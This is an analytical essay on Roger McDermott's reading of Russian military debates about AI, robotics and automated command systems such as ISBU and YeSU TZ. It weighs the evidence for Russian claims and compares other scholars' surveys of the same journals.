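# Roger McDermott's reading of Russian military debates on artificial intelligence

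## Who is Roger McDermott, and how does he study Russian military thinking?

Roger N. McDermott studies the Russian armed forces, mainly by reading what Russian officers, officials and arms makers write in their own language. He focuses on the modernisation that began in late 2008, after the war with Georgia showed how badly Russian headquarters communicated. Moscow wanted to replace an army designed for mass mobilisation with a smaller one that could gather information, decide and strike faster than its opponent. McDermott treats artificial intelligence as one part of that effort, alongside drones, electronic warfare, precision weapons and, above all, computerised command.

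### Career and writings

McDermott earned his degree in modern history at Oxford, according to the speaker's notice for a talk in APAN's *Project Connect*, a series on a US military website. The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn, made him a non-resident research fellow in April 2016. ICDS's profile, *Roger N. McDermott*, still lists him as a fellow, though it includes no work later than 2017. It also lists him as a senior fellow in Eurasian military studies at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, and as senior international research fellow for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office at Fort Leavenworth. In 2022 his book described him as a Jamestown senior fellow and a visiting senior research fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's College London.

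*Roger N. McDermott*, a page on the website of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes him in 2026 as a senior fellow of the Saratoga Foundation in Washington. It mentions none of his older posts, but the profile is only two sentences long, so this is weak evidence that he has left them. The Jamestown and King's posts were probably current in 2022 and may have ended since.

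McDermott wrote most of his work on AI and automated command in the three years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2019 he reported a Russian advance in command software in *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control*, an article for Eurasia Daily Monitor, the Jamestown Foundation newsletter he wrote for weekly. A long study with the American officer Charles Bartles came out in Hamburg in October 2020. His Jamestown paper on the same theme, *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making*, has references dated as late as January 2021. That February he and four co-authors published an ICDS report on Russian military robots, and in October he published a survey of Russian theories of future war. The survey and the decision-making paper share their titles with the opening chapters of his 2022 book, *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*.

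In 2026 McDermott turned to how Russian forces adapt. *Russia's Most Dangerous Military Adaptation Is Recovery*, a commentary for RUSI, deals with how quickly they restore command and supply after an attack. In a September opinion piece for Breaking Defense, he argues that NATO measures Russian adaptation wrongly. He also translated and edited a book by Aleksandr Svechin, the Soviet strategist whom the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, likes to quote.

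McDermott writes these works for much the same reader, a defence planner in a NATO country. He treats AI as a military capability that the Alliance must assess, and does not write as a theorist of AI safety.

### From a drone to a gun

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment by which commanders gather information, make decisions and direct forces. An automated control system (ASU in its Russian abbreviation) does part of this work, using computers and communications to collect battlefield data, transmit orders and help staff plan. *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (Tucker, 2021) quotes the Russian military's encyclopedia, which defines an ASU by the command functions it automates. There are many such systems, for different services and levels of command. They do not have to contain AI, and the Soviet Union had automated systems in its strategic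 missile forces and air defences in the 1960s.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone passes over an enemy howitzer hidden under trees.

1. The drone's operator notices the gun on his screen and marks its position. AI could do the noticing, if somebody has trained it on enough pictures of half-hidden howitzers.
2. The ASU carries the report to headquarters and puts a symbol on the commander's electronic map. This is plain automation.
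3. Another drone reports a howitzer two hundred metres away. It may be the same one. A fixed rule can merge any two reports that lie close together in place and time; a trained model might weigh the terrain and the gun's earlier movements, and guess where it will go next.
4. Software finds which batteries are in range, checks their ammunition and works out how to aim. All of this is arithmetic.
5. The software ranks the choices: the nearest battery can fire now, a better-supplied one in four minutes. This is decision support, meaning software that sorts, forecasts or recommends while a human commander decides. The ranking could come from a formula whose weights an officer has set, or from AI.
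6. The commander chooses.
7. The ASU sends the order to the battery, and the drone watches where the shells fall so that the gunners can correct their aim. Again, plain automation is enough.

Network-centric warfare is the attempt to make this chain normal for a whole force. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) opens with a Russian definition: a network links sensors, decision-makers and weapons, everyone on it sees the same situation, and the pace of operations rises. Without such a network, the drone belongs to the reconnaissance branch and the gun to the artillery, so a report has to go up through one hierarchy and then down through the other. McDermott says that Russian command still ran on paper in the early 2000s. An army starting from there could become much faster with the electronic map, the aiming calculations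 and the digital link, without using any AI.

Russian accounts often fail to distinguish the two, as his 2019 article shows. It concerned a defence ministry software package that offers a field commander several ranked courses of action within seconds. McDermott described the breakthrough as uniting AI with "Big Data". The article also quotes a more specific account in the newspaper *Izvestia* from Viktor Murakhovsky, the editor of a Russian defence magazine. Murakhovsky called the package one element of an ASU, whose main task was to automate calculations that staff officers used to do almost by hand. He mentioned AI for only one function, estimating the chances of taking particular ground, and added that accuracy depended on the source data and the "prescribed algorithms". So most of what he described is the same kind of arithmetic and ranking as in the howitzer example. Nobody quoted in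 the article says whether any part of the software had learned from data.

The distinction still matters to analysts. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats automated command systems, drone-management software and emerging AI applications as separate things. The Russian term for military robots, "robotechnical complex" (RTK), needs the same care. It means an uncrewed system together with its control equipment, and it covers vehicles that a soldier steers by radio as well as those that steer themselves.

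### Wishes, programmes and policy

The most theoretical of McDermott's sources is *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"). *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), a review for the NATO Defense College, calls it the flagship journal of the General Staff, the central planning body of the Russian armed forces. Most of what it publishes is argument rather than a statement of the General Staff's plans. An article can show that serious people are paying attention to a problem and how they frame it, but its author may be alone in wanting the remedy he proposes.

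*Armeiskii Sbornik* ("Army Digest") is more practical. For example, McDermott's notes cite a 2015 article there on the prospects for artillery and its ammunition. Such articles are good evidence of what specialists think units lack, but much weaker evidence that units will get it.

An article's author matters as much as where it was published. In *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, McDermott (2021) borrows a grouping from the American specialist Timothy Thomas, who sorts authors by office and reputation and notes which articles come first in a journal issue. McDermott's Russian contacts told him that researchers at the General Staff's Centre for Military-Strategic Research ranked highest. But McDermott also quotes the military scientist Sergei Chvarkov, who said in 2020 that the institutions supplying the leadership with ideas about future war had for years done "mostly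 initiative research". This seems to mean work they chose for themselves, in which case a paper from a prestigious institute need not reflect an order from above.

Three cases in McDermott's work show the difference between a forecast, a research agenda and a policy. In January 2021 Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff's academy, listed 18 trends in military technology, including self-learning AI for tasks from reconnaissance to strategic forecasting. Despite his rank, this was still a forecast, and McDermott calls the idea potentially revolutionary "if the state adopts the necessary measures". Gerasimov went further in a March 2019 speech, using his authority to set military scientists a research agenda that included digital technology, robotics and unmanned systems. The defence ministry's decision to set aside more than 21 billion roubles (about $330 million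 at the time) for one automated command system, Akatsiya-M, was a policy. An analyst who finds all three in print within a couple of years can easily treat them all as evidence of the same progress.

Speeches by the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff are the best guide to what the leadership wants, but they reveal little about its current capabilities. The same is true of President Putin's statements. T2COM (2025), a US Army paper, quotes his April 2025 call for domestic AI in automated command systems. The call shows an official aim but does not prove that a working product exists.

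The defence press is useful for dates, names, budgets and occasional candid expert comment, but much of it passes on ministry announcements. McDermott's 2019 article relies heavily on such announcements. The ministry announced a breakthrough, *Izvestia* reported it with approving comment, and McDermott concluded that Russian command was now faster than NATO's. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, then reported that an analysis had found the Russian system to have surpassed NATO's existing capacities, which made the ministry's claim about itself look like an outside finding. McDermott added context about earlier Russian systems and a recent exercise, but cited no independent measurement of speed on either side.

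Manufacturers' descriptions call for the most skepticism. For YeSU TZ, the army's automated system for tactical units, the decision-making paper repeats performance figures attributed to the company that develops and sells it, Sozvezdiye, including a threefold cut in the time needed to command troops. About a page later, McDermott himself writes that automated command "dramatically increases the speed and efficiency" of Russian decisions in combat, with no test from outside the company to support the claim. The paper's conclusion is more careful and says that only part of the force has the equipment.

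### Working without the rulebook

The current regulations on how Russian commanders plan a battle are classified, and McDermott says he has no access to them. Vocabulary is another obstacle. American and other NATO officers learn a "military decision-making process", a fixed series of steps from receiving a mission to issuing orders. Russian publications use that term only about foreign armies, and McDermott could not find it in the Russian military encyclopedia or dictionary. Russian publications also use "anti-access/area denial", the Western name for keeping an enemy out of a region with missiles and other weapons, in this way. A researcher who searches Russian texts for these Western terms may therefore mistake Russian views of NATO for a description of Russia.

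He does not conclude that the Russians have no such process. The military dictionary sets out how a commander draws up a combat order (*boyevoy prikaz*), with its mission, priorities and tasks for each subordinate force, and producing one requires a regular way of making decisions. McDermott then infers how the process works from what outsiders can see. The structure of commands created after 2008 shows who answers to whom, large exercises show which headquarters the General Staff wants to practise together, and professional articles show what officers complain about. He also spoke to retired Russian officers by video link in late 2020.

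This is reasonable, but some of the evidence is weak. He writes that a 2018 exercise in southern Russia "undoubtedly" tested the decision process, but he infers this from the exercise's size and form. The paper's flow chart of that process comes from a LiveJournal blog. His account of how Russian commanders behave in practice relies largely on conversations with US officers in 2018 and on a 2003 article by an American major, which draws on Western officers who had worked with Russian commanders in the Balkans. His earlier study with Bartles had somewhat better evidence at the battalion level. It drew on ground forces' combat regulations, training materials and discussions with post-Soviet officers, though he and Bartles lacked the current regulations there too.

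Other specialists face the same limitation. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues also relied on open Russian-language sources for *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), a broad survey from the American research organisation CNA. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) warns that it is often difficult to tell whether the Russian defence ministry has used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine or elsewhere.

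McDermott has also lost some of his sources because of the war. In the acknowledgements to his book *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*, he leaves his Russian colleagues anonymous and describes his discussions with them as useful up until 24 February 2022. Bartles adds in the foreword that Russian analysts and bloggers, normally talkative, had gone quiet under laws that threaten prison for discussing military operations. The journals kept appearing, so he now relies more on published theory.

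McDermott handles Russian source material more warily than he did in 2019. His 2026 RUSI commentary opens with a Russian divisional commander assuring Putin that his troops were fighting almost without a break while battalions under restoration continued training. McDermott labels this "Kremlin messaging" and uses it only as a clue to how the army wants to present itself. He also discusses articles by a General Staff Academy author on keeping command systems working under attack, but says they do not prove a mature capability across the force.

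## What do Russian officers and theorists want from AI and robots, in his account?

The Russian officers McDermott reads want machines that find targets sooner, fire faster and go where soldiers would die or hesitate. Few of them say much about AI. Most of the texts he cites list robots among other future weapons and mention AI, if at all, as something that might one day let robots work without an operator. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey et al., 2021) gathers most of these texts. McDermott wrote this ICDS report with Sten Allik, Sean Fahey, Tomas Jermalavičius and Konrad Muzyka, and its conclusions are shared by all five.

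### Forecasts of a robotic battlefield

Colonel Aleksandr Kondratyev studied foreign armies for the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Between 2007 and 2010 he wrote in *Voennaya Mysl* and several defence periodicals about how the United States and China were building network-centric forces. He wrote about networks rather than AI, and did a great deal to explain them to Russian readers. But Allik and colleagues say he generally warned against relying on technology alone to solve the armed forces' deeper problems.

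McDermott finds the same caution in later writers. Sergei Chvarkov, writing in the weekly *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* in February 2020, argued that a passion for technology alone would increase combat power and the military budget without solving the problem of war, because every new weapon leads somebody to develop a better defence. Andrei Kokoshin, a civilian theorist who strongly favours networked forces, has also warned against expecting technology to decide everything.

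Sergei Chekinov, a reserve colonel, and Sergei Bogdanov, a retired lieutenant general, are much bolder. Both are researchers at the General Staff's Centre for Military-Strategic Research. Their 2015 forecast in *Voennaya Mysl* looked 30 to 50 years ahead and predicted that "robot-controlled weapons", together with precision missiles, aerospace weapons and remotely piloted aircraft, would bring overwhelming superiority. In their scenario, a war opens with an electronic attack that merges into massed cruise missile launches, while drones and robots add to the strikes. The decisive part lasts about a month.

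The same article predicts orbital battle stations and weapons that cause earthquakes and typhoons, which is a good reason to read its predictions about robots as long-range speculation. Allik and colleagues concede that such theorists give no tangible idea of how large a role robots will play. McDermott still thinks Chekinov and Bogdanov's views carry weight in defence planning, because the leadership shares many of their priorities: electronic warfare, information warfare, networked command and precision strike. But robots are not on his list, so his argument is weak evidence that anybody was planning around their predictions about robots.

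Gerasimov's contribution is authoritative but very short. On 24 March 2018 he told the Academy of Military Sciences, which brings together military and civilian specialists, that wide use of precision and other new weapons, "including robotic ones", would be a fundamental feature of future conflicts, and that the enemy's economy and system of state command would be the first targets. The passage that Allik and colleagues quote does not mention AI, and they added the italics to the words about robots. McDermott covered the speech that April in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Gerasimov Outlines Russian General Staff's Perspectives on Future Warfare*, noting that Gerasimov placed his remarks in the context of Russia's worsening relations with the United States and NATO.

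Vladimir Ostankov, a retired lieutenant general who once headed the centre where Chekinov and Bogdanov work, does mention AI in his article "Intimidation with hypersonics", published in the weekly *Voyenno-promyshlennyy kuryer* ("Military-Industrial Courier") on 28 May 2019. He expected AI to play a much greater role and to robotise the battlefield, though not to remove the need for people. He also expected armies to strike mostly from a distance, with no pauses between actions. Ostankov drew on Russian experience in Syria, and said that the General Staff had set up a unit to work on systems that link reconnaissance directly to strikes. Allik and colleagues think it "highly likely" that this unit also helps decide what military robots should be able to do. They may be right, but Ostankov does not say so in the passages they quote.

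McDermott discusses AI only briefly in his October 2021 paper on the changing character of war, which is mostly about precision weapons, electronic warfare and information. Most of that discussion draws on Colonel General Zarudnitskiy's list of 18 trends. Zarudnitskiy expected to see self-learning systems, robots working in groups, and AI that lets robots do more kinds of jobs by themselves. He also foresaw a move from controlling a robot to "assigning tasks to a robot", which would leave the machine to work out the details. McDermott calls Zarudnitskiy's combination of weapons in space with AI that learns, forecasts and contributes to decisions potentially revolutionary. He adds that carrying out these ideas would take Russia away from its Soviet inheritance, which he otherwise sees in much of what these theorists write.

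### Guns without crews

The most practical text in the collection is "Robots Fight", which S. Zyuzin, S. Umerenkov and S. Shadrin published in *Armeiskii Sbornik* in May 2019. They want to automate artillery fire so that guns take less time to reload. The army could fit modules or attachments to its existing weapons, so that soldiers can operate them by remote control with no crew aboard, or it could build new robotic systems that are remote-controlled, semi-automatic or fully automatic.

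They could point to some hardware. The army was testing and accepting robots that could fire on armour and infantry within visual range, up to four to six kilometres. From 2020 it was also due to receive the Koalitsiya-SV, a 152-millimetre gun with automated loading and aiming and a declared range of 70 kilometres. None of this has to involve AI, since a mechanical arm can load a shell by repeating the same movement. Russian developers were still testing automated loading on a smaller scale in 2026. *Russia Unveils Robotic Mortar Platform After Getting Shredded by Ukrainian Ground Drones* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes footage of an uncrewed vehicle that reloaded its mortar in about five seconds.

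An annex to the ICDS report reproduces the article's list of eleven uses for ground robots, most of which have little to do with guns:

- breaking through a prepared defence
- holding robotic firing positions in front of the main defence
- covering advancing troops with fire and suppressing enemy weapons
- scouting for the artillery and supporting its fire
- handling dangerous munitions, and emergency work at bases and arsenals
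- recovering casualties and damaged equipment
- laying and clearing mines
- checking for radiation, chemicals and biological agents
- laying smoke under enemy fire
- carrying ammunition and fuel to units under fire
- guarding borders, bases, mountain passes and road junctions

A second list gives 17 requirements for the machines. One is AI, which the three authors define as the ability to carry out a mission independently when the situation is uncertain. Several others concern communications, such as jam-resistant radio channels, relays through drones and satellites, and standard control stations. The authors also ask for remote control, software control and automation supervised by an operator. They seem to want a robot that normally stays connected to an operator but can keep working if the link fails.

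The three authors regret how little progress anyone had made in applying AI to field artillery. They cite the chief of the Missile Troops and Artillery, Lieutenant General M. M. Matveyevskiy, who called automation of artillery units a priority. Allik and colleagues conclude from the article that the armed forces had an identifiable demand for such systems at every level, and that commanders were already thinking about how to use them. One journal article and a general's endorsement are thin evidence for so broad a conclusion. The complaint is better evidence that little progress had been made, because people who wanted AI in the artillery had good reason to mention any successes they knew of.

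### Why robots, and who pulls the trigger?

Allik and colleagues put fear of falling behind first among Russia's motives. They say Russia develops robots because it sees other leading armies doing so. They quote a 2016 article by Sergei Makarenko, who wrote that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030, and that units equipped with them would become two to two and a half times as capable. Even if he was wrong about American expectations, the article shows what a Russian specialist was telling his readers.

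They also argue that Western armies want robots mainly to save soldiers' lives, while Russia wants them mainly to fight more effectively. A machine does not feel fear, stress or fatigue. A commander can send it through a defended line and accept its loss. While it finds the enemy and holds him in place, the manned force behind it keeps moving. In defence, robots can be the first to meet the enemy.

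In *Voyenno-promyshlennyy kuryer* in September 2015, Leonid Orlenko argued that a robotic infantry company would have seven times the firepower of an ordinary one and operate three times as fast, with 20% fewer personnel. Allik and colleagues warn against taking these figures as absolute, and they cite no trial or calculation behind them. The figures show only why the idea appeals to planners, which is how Allik and colleagues use them. Even Orlenko, who was promoting the idea, kept four-fifths of the soldiers, so the benefit he projected was much more in firepower than in reduced personnel.

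The contrast with the West is probably too sharp, though. Many of the eleven uses in *Armeiskii Sbornik* would spare soldiers dangerous work, such as clearing mines and carrying ammunition under fire. According to *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, the Russians hope for cheap machines that make operations more effective and reduce losses and the need for manpower. A Russian officer can want all of these things at once. Allik and colleagues may well be right about which matters most, but the only Russian they cite at that point is a defence ministry engineer, who said in a documentary that soldiers in combat make just 15 to 20% of their decisions consciously.

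They conclude that Russian military thinkers generally expect a human operator to keep the "trigger", but admit they are not certain what the trigger covers. An operator might approve every shot, or he might send an armed robot into a street with orders to destroy any military vehicle it finds there during the next hour. A person has given permission in both cases, but in the second the robot chooses its own targets and nobody checks them first. A Russian official could therefore truthfully say that a human had decided, even if one authorisation covered an entire autonomous mission.

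Zarudnitskiy's phrase about assigning tasks to a robot fits the broader meaning more easily, but it does not settle the matter, because a task can be as narrow as watching a road. Allik and colleagues say that Russian authors have not specified how much autonomy they want and expect it to develop gradually and differently for each function. A robot might therefore drive itself long before anyone lets it choose targets.

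The five authors give more weight to circumstances than to theory, and think Russia "might end up going much further" in letting machines kill than its theorists suggest. Buildings block radio signals, and a robot that needs constant instructions is of little use when it loses its link. Russia also wants a pace of operations that soldiers cannot sustain, and it has shown persistent disregard for civilian casualties in its recent wars. The prediction is plausible, but it rests on these incentives, and the authors do not claim to have found a Russian plan to go that far.

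Russian officials have continued to promise human control. Bendett (2023) reports in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that the defence ministry released a document in March 2023 that committed to it for many aspects of military AI. But he found Russian experts who thought their military intended to move from human to machine decisions. He also doubted whether a person could keep making the right final choice as the pace of combat rose. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's agency for experimental military technology, said that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they could act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

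### Marker, Mars and Kudesnik

McDermott looked at the machines themselves in *Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application*, which he wrote for Eurasia Daily Monitor in June 2019, just before a large arms exhibition in Moscow. He had little information about them. The Advanced Research Foundation had released a video of Marker, a compact test vehicle armed with two anti-tank missiles and a Kalashnikov. Marker could work by remote control or take its targets from the sight of an accompanying soldier's weapon. Its designers wanted to reduce the operator's role, but a person still did the aiming in both modes.

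Reports disagreed about what Mars was. Some described a robotic truck that delivered cargo and evacuated the wounded, and said that the airborne forces had already tried it at their school in Ryazan. Others said it was also a rocket system. Kudesnik was a training simulator for paratroopers. Its designers had reportedly concentrated on AI, and it had "automated functions", but McDermott could find few details of either. A colonel at the Ryazan school put the airborne forces' patents at 30 to 40 a year, but that doesn't show that any particular robot worked.

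McDermott says that precise specifications were scarce and that he did not know how much the ministry was spending. He also writes that combat robots were "certainly in existence" and sees a determined, long-term state plan behind them, which is easier to believe in than the capability. To support his statement that leading theorists consistently refer to the growing role of AI and robotics, he cites one issue of *Voennaya Mysl*, No. 4 of 2013, which was six years old by then. Ostankov's article, published only weeks earlier, would have been better evidence.

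The ICDS report is more sceptical about individual machines. Its annex, which appeared 20 months later, still has question marks for Marker's weight, range and speed. It lists Mars as an unarmed vehicle that can carry six men or about 500 kilograms of supplies. In 2019 the army adopted the Uran-9, an armed robot that weighs as much as a small tank, even though trials in Syria the year before had exposed serious deficiencies. Independent reporting cast doubt on claims by Russian state media that two other armed robots had fought in Syria. Allik and colleagues expected that many of the robots on display would never become real capabilities, and thought Russian AI probably would not be good enough for autonomous ground vehicles in the near future. They still insisted that the publicity stunts should not distract NATO from how seriously Moscow took the subject.

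### Other readers of the same journals

We can check whether McDermott and his co-authors read this literature fairly against two other studies. One, by Fink, reviews a single article by Major General V. M. Burenok in the April 2021 issue of *Voennaya Mysl*. Burenok, a reserve officer, heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and used to run a defence ministry institute for weapons planning. He is at least as hopeful as anybody McDermott quotes. He thinks AI can radically change armed struggle, and lists nine military uses for it, from robots and reconnaissance to propaganda and the supply of spare parts.

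Burenok is also much stricter about what counts as AI. He complains of a "fashionable tendency" in the Russian media and military writing to apply the name to anything with simple programmed commands. The reports about Kudesnik are a good example. He thinks AI has to learn, adapt and make decisions when information is incomplete. He names five unsolved problems, including how to model human reasoning about a battle and how to get a machine to understand an informal order in an emergency. He ends by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking a path that is very risky for all of humanity.

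Puranen and Kukkola (2025) conducted a broader survey in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*. They collected Russian military journal articles from 2014 to October 2024, grouped the articles' claims about AI by theme, and identified seven core assumptions. Two of these, smarter command and the robotisation of warfare, match what McDermott found, as does the fear of falling behind the United States. They cite McDermott for background, so their study is not wholly independent of his, but most of their evidence comes directly from Russian journals.

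The Russian authors expect robots to reduce casualties, which again suggests that the ICDS report overstated the contrast with the West. Articles from 2021 and 2023 put autonomous combat robots 10 to 15 years away. Some Russian authors claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, a figure that deserves the same treatment as Orlenko's.

The clearest disagreement is about ethics. In February 2021 Allik and colleagues wrote that legal, ethical and moral concerns did not hold back Russia's approach as they did the West's. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian military scholars raised the ethical risks of AI in combat from the early 2020s. One article they cite, on the safety of military AI, came out two months after the ICDS report, in the same issue as Burenok's warning. Both claims can be true, because a state can ignore its military academics' concerns, but it would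 be wrong to conclude from the report that Russian theorists do not care about ethics.

Two of Puranen and Kukkola's seven assumptions are about nuclear deterrence and national sovereignty. In the journals, Russian authors worry that AI could help an enemy find and destroy Russia's nuclear forces, or influence its population. McDermott hardly mentions this concern in his account of AI. He writes for defence planners and mostly treats AI as something Russia will use on the battlefield. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than as an opportunity. Compared with their Chinese counterparts, these scholars treat AI as a useful new tool and seldom expect it to transform war altogether.

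## How did he think AI would change Russian command, and what limits did he see?

McDermott expected software to give Russian commanders more information and spare them most of the staff work that comes before a decision. In November 2019 he went further and wrote that Russia had already overtaken NATO. His longer studies of 2020 and 2021 make more modest claims, and the systems they describe consist mostly of communications and arithmetic.

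### The breakthrough of November 2019

In a Eurasia Daily Monitor article on 20 November 2019, McDermott described software that ranks courses of action, which the ministry called a combat control information system, or ISBU. He wrote that it combined AI with big data (very large and varied collections of records) and put Russian automated command "beyond the existing capabilities" of NATO's militaries. He added that Russian decision-making had already been faster because it had fewer steps, and that the gap would now grow.

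Nearly all of this rests on one *Izvestia* report of 13 November. Army Recognition, a defence news site, summarised the same report in English and attributed the claim about AI to unnamed defence ministry sources, who spoke only of "artificial intelligence elements". McDermott dropped the word "elements". He quotes two outside experts, Murakhovsky and Denis Kuskov, who heads a telecommunications consultancy, but no officer who had used the system.

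McDermott says that the forces tried out the ISBU in September 2019 at Tsentr-2019, a large strategic exercise. RFE/RL's *Russian Military, Command Control Exceeds NATO Capacities* put the exercise at 128,000 personnel and 600 aircraft and helicopters. But the systems McDermott lists as on trial there are Akatsiya-M, YeSU TZ and the airborne forces' Andromeda, and the only test he describes concerned viruses and malware. Army Recognition's *Russia tested equipments to protect battlefield communications* covers the same test and warns that an enemy who blocked these systems would deprive the forces of information. Another 2019 Army Recognition summary says that the exercise tested software for choosing where to put combat vehicles so that they could hit the enemy without being easy targets. It says that AI did part of that work and the commander made the final decision. The reports say that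 answers will come in seconds, and Murakhovsky said that manual work used to take several times as long. But none of the reports gives a measured time, an error rate or the result of a trial against a headquarters working by hand.

It is unclear whether the ISBU was in regular use. One Army Recognition summary said it had been in testing since 2018 and was already operating, while the other said commanders of military districts and armies would receive it "from 2020". Sputnik's *Artificial intelligence IQ Over 9,000* (2019) reported that the military "will get" such a system. Military Review's unsigned article *information system of combat control in the domestic and foreign press* pointed out that nobody had specified which formations had it. The article also called McDermott's assessment "very pleasant" and presented it as foreign recognition of Russian success, although he had taken his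 facts from the Russian press.

All this was reason enough for NATO to take the system seriously, but it did not show that Russian command was faster.

### From Moscow down to the squad

The system he describes is a hierarchy of headquarters with different software at different levels. At the top is the National Defence Management Centre (NTsUO), which opened in Moscow in December 2014 to connect Russia's military and security leadership in real time. Below it are the joint strategic commands, which are the military districts in their wartime role and numbered five by January 2021. In war, each commander controls almost all the forces in his area, while the General Staff keeps control of strategic missiles, airborne troops and military intelligence's special forces. The armies and corps one level down were receiving the Akatsiya-M software. YeSU TZ serves all levels from the division to the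 individual soldier, except in the airborne forces, which use Andromeda.

Suppose a brigade has orders to take a town. The table shows how information would move through the system, as the 2019 article and McDermott and Bartles describe it.

| Stage | What happens | AI or automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Data come in | Drones, satellites and scouts report on the enemy. Subordinate units enter their losses, fuel, ammunition and even morale. | Automation |
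| Software calculates | It compares the two sides' strength and works out march times, artillery fire and supplies. | Automation, using formulas that officers once worked through by hand |
| Software offers options | The ISBU ranks courses of action by time, expected losses or use of resources. | Mostly automation. Ministry sources reported "elements" of AI, and Murakhovsky mentioned AI for estimating the chances of taking ground. |
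| The commander decides | He chooses which enemy forces to destroy, in what order and with what, and gives each unit its task. | Human decision |
| Orders leave | The network sends them to laptops in companies and higher headquarters, and to tablets in platoons and squads. | Automation |

Russian officers have long calculated a "correlation of forces and means", which compares the combat power of the two sides after adjusting for weapons, training, terrain, morale and who is attacking. They use it to estimate the probability of success. Staffs used to do much of this work with nomograms, printed charts on which an officer laid a ruler across several scales and read off the answer. Programmers have since turned the formulas and charts into software.

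McDermott and Bartles argue that Russia gains more from such software than NATO does. Russian tactical planning already consists largely of formulas and rehearsed drills, which a computer can handle, whereas NATO planning depends on estimates that staff officers produce themselves. This is McDermott's best argument for a Russian advantage, but it doesn't depend on AI. Both of his long studies describe the command systems without mentioning AI. The closest they come is the developer's promise of "intellectual" support for commanders' decisions, which could mean any kind of decision support.

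Some of the gain in speed came from the reforms after 2008 rather than from computers. Those reforms meant that an order passed through 5 stages instead of 16.

Limited communications capacity also casts doubt on the big data part of the claim. Kuskov told *Izvestia* that the technology could transfer "virtually unlimited amounts of data" from the battlefield, including video. But McDermott and Bartles found that the ground forces were evidently short of satellite capacity and relied mainly on high-frequency radio over long distances. This kind of radio reaches beyond the horizon but carries little data, so a distant headquarters could hardly count on live video from every unit.

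### Decades of delay, and 75 minutes on paper

The Soviet government ordered an automated system for its frontline forces in 1964. Parts of that system, Manevr, reached the troops only in the late 1980s. In 2000 Putin ordered the defence industry to develop YeSU TZ, and more than 50 enterprises worked on it under Sozvezdiye, a company in Voronezh. When soldiers tried it in 2010, they complained that the displays were too detailed to use. Officials publicly worried that it might not survive in combat.

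The worst moment came after the Kavkaz-2012 exercise, when the General Staff received a report listing more than 200 flaws and recommended cancelling the contract. Dmitry Rogozin, who oversaw the defence industry for the government, saved the project. The testers attributed 160 of the flaws to human error, so the ministry gave more attention to training. That figure may understate the developer's responsibility, because users' mistakes are partly a design problem if they have already complained that a screen is too difficult.

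The ministry and the General Staff judged a new test at Kavkaz-2016 successful. McDermott and Bartles conclude only that some, if not all, of the technical problems may have been solved. In *Tracing Russia’s Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*, published by the Jamestown Foundation at about the same time, McDermott writes that the exercise proved the new technology worked. The cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, because both accounts rely on what Russian officers said about their own systems. Cost was another obstacle, at about 8 billion roubles ($123 million) to equip one brigade, and industry could supply three brigades a year.

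McDermott's Jamestown Foundation paper on decision-making reproduces the developer's figures from a December 2020 article by the Moscow analyst Petr Nikolayev. Sozvezdiye promised to cut the control cycle, for both troops and weapons, to a third of its length without automation. Information about the enemy would be five times as up to date, and information about Russian troops three times. The company also set time limits:

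- 10 minutes to collect data and put them on the map
- 60 minutes to decide to fight and plot the decision
- 5 minutes to give subordinates their tasks
- 5 minutes to process a combat report
- 1 minute to find one's own position and those of subordinate vehicles

The design targets for collecting information, deciding and giving tasks add up to 75 minutes. This total is only illustrative, since it was not measured in combat and some of the work might overlap in practice.

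The decision takes 60 of the 75 minutes, so perfect sensors and instant communications would save at most 15 minutes. Making the cycle much shorter requires faster decisions, which is why software that proposes and ranks plans would appeal to the ministry.

The developer gave these targets a probability of 0.95. If that applies to each of the three steps separately, and delays in one don't affect the others, the chance of finishing all three on time is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Roughly one cycle in seven would run late even if the equipment performed as promised.

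### Separate systems and missing standards

Faster software does little for headquarters that plan separately. If an air commander plans separately from a brigade, a better network only lets the brigade see his finished plan sooner. At a conference of the Academy of Military Sciences in January 2016, Major General I. A. Fedotov of the General Staff's Centre for Military-Strategic Research complained that Russian command still followed hierarchies built for narrow, fixed tasks. The air force and navy had traditionally planned from their own command posts, mostly in support of the ground forces.

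The software was divided in the same way. Murakhovsky, who explained the ISBU to *Izvestia* in 2019, pointed out in 2016 that paratroopers sometimes fight beside motorised infantry and tanks. Their commanders need each other's information whether they use Andromeda or YeSU TZ. McDermott and Bartles thought a new generation of systems would probably not be integrated well enough until between 2025 and 2030.

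Interoperability, the ability of different systems and units to exchange and use information, depends on common standards. A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov wrote in the academy's journal, *Vestnik*, in 2017 that NATO had a document setting out such standards and Russia did not. Judging from open sources, nobody was working on one either. They concluded that, if so, Russian forces would be unable to oppose a potential enemy in network-centric warfare and might lose command and control. However, Russia could have had a secret standard.

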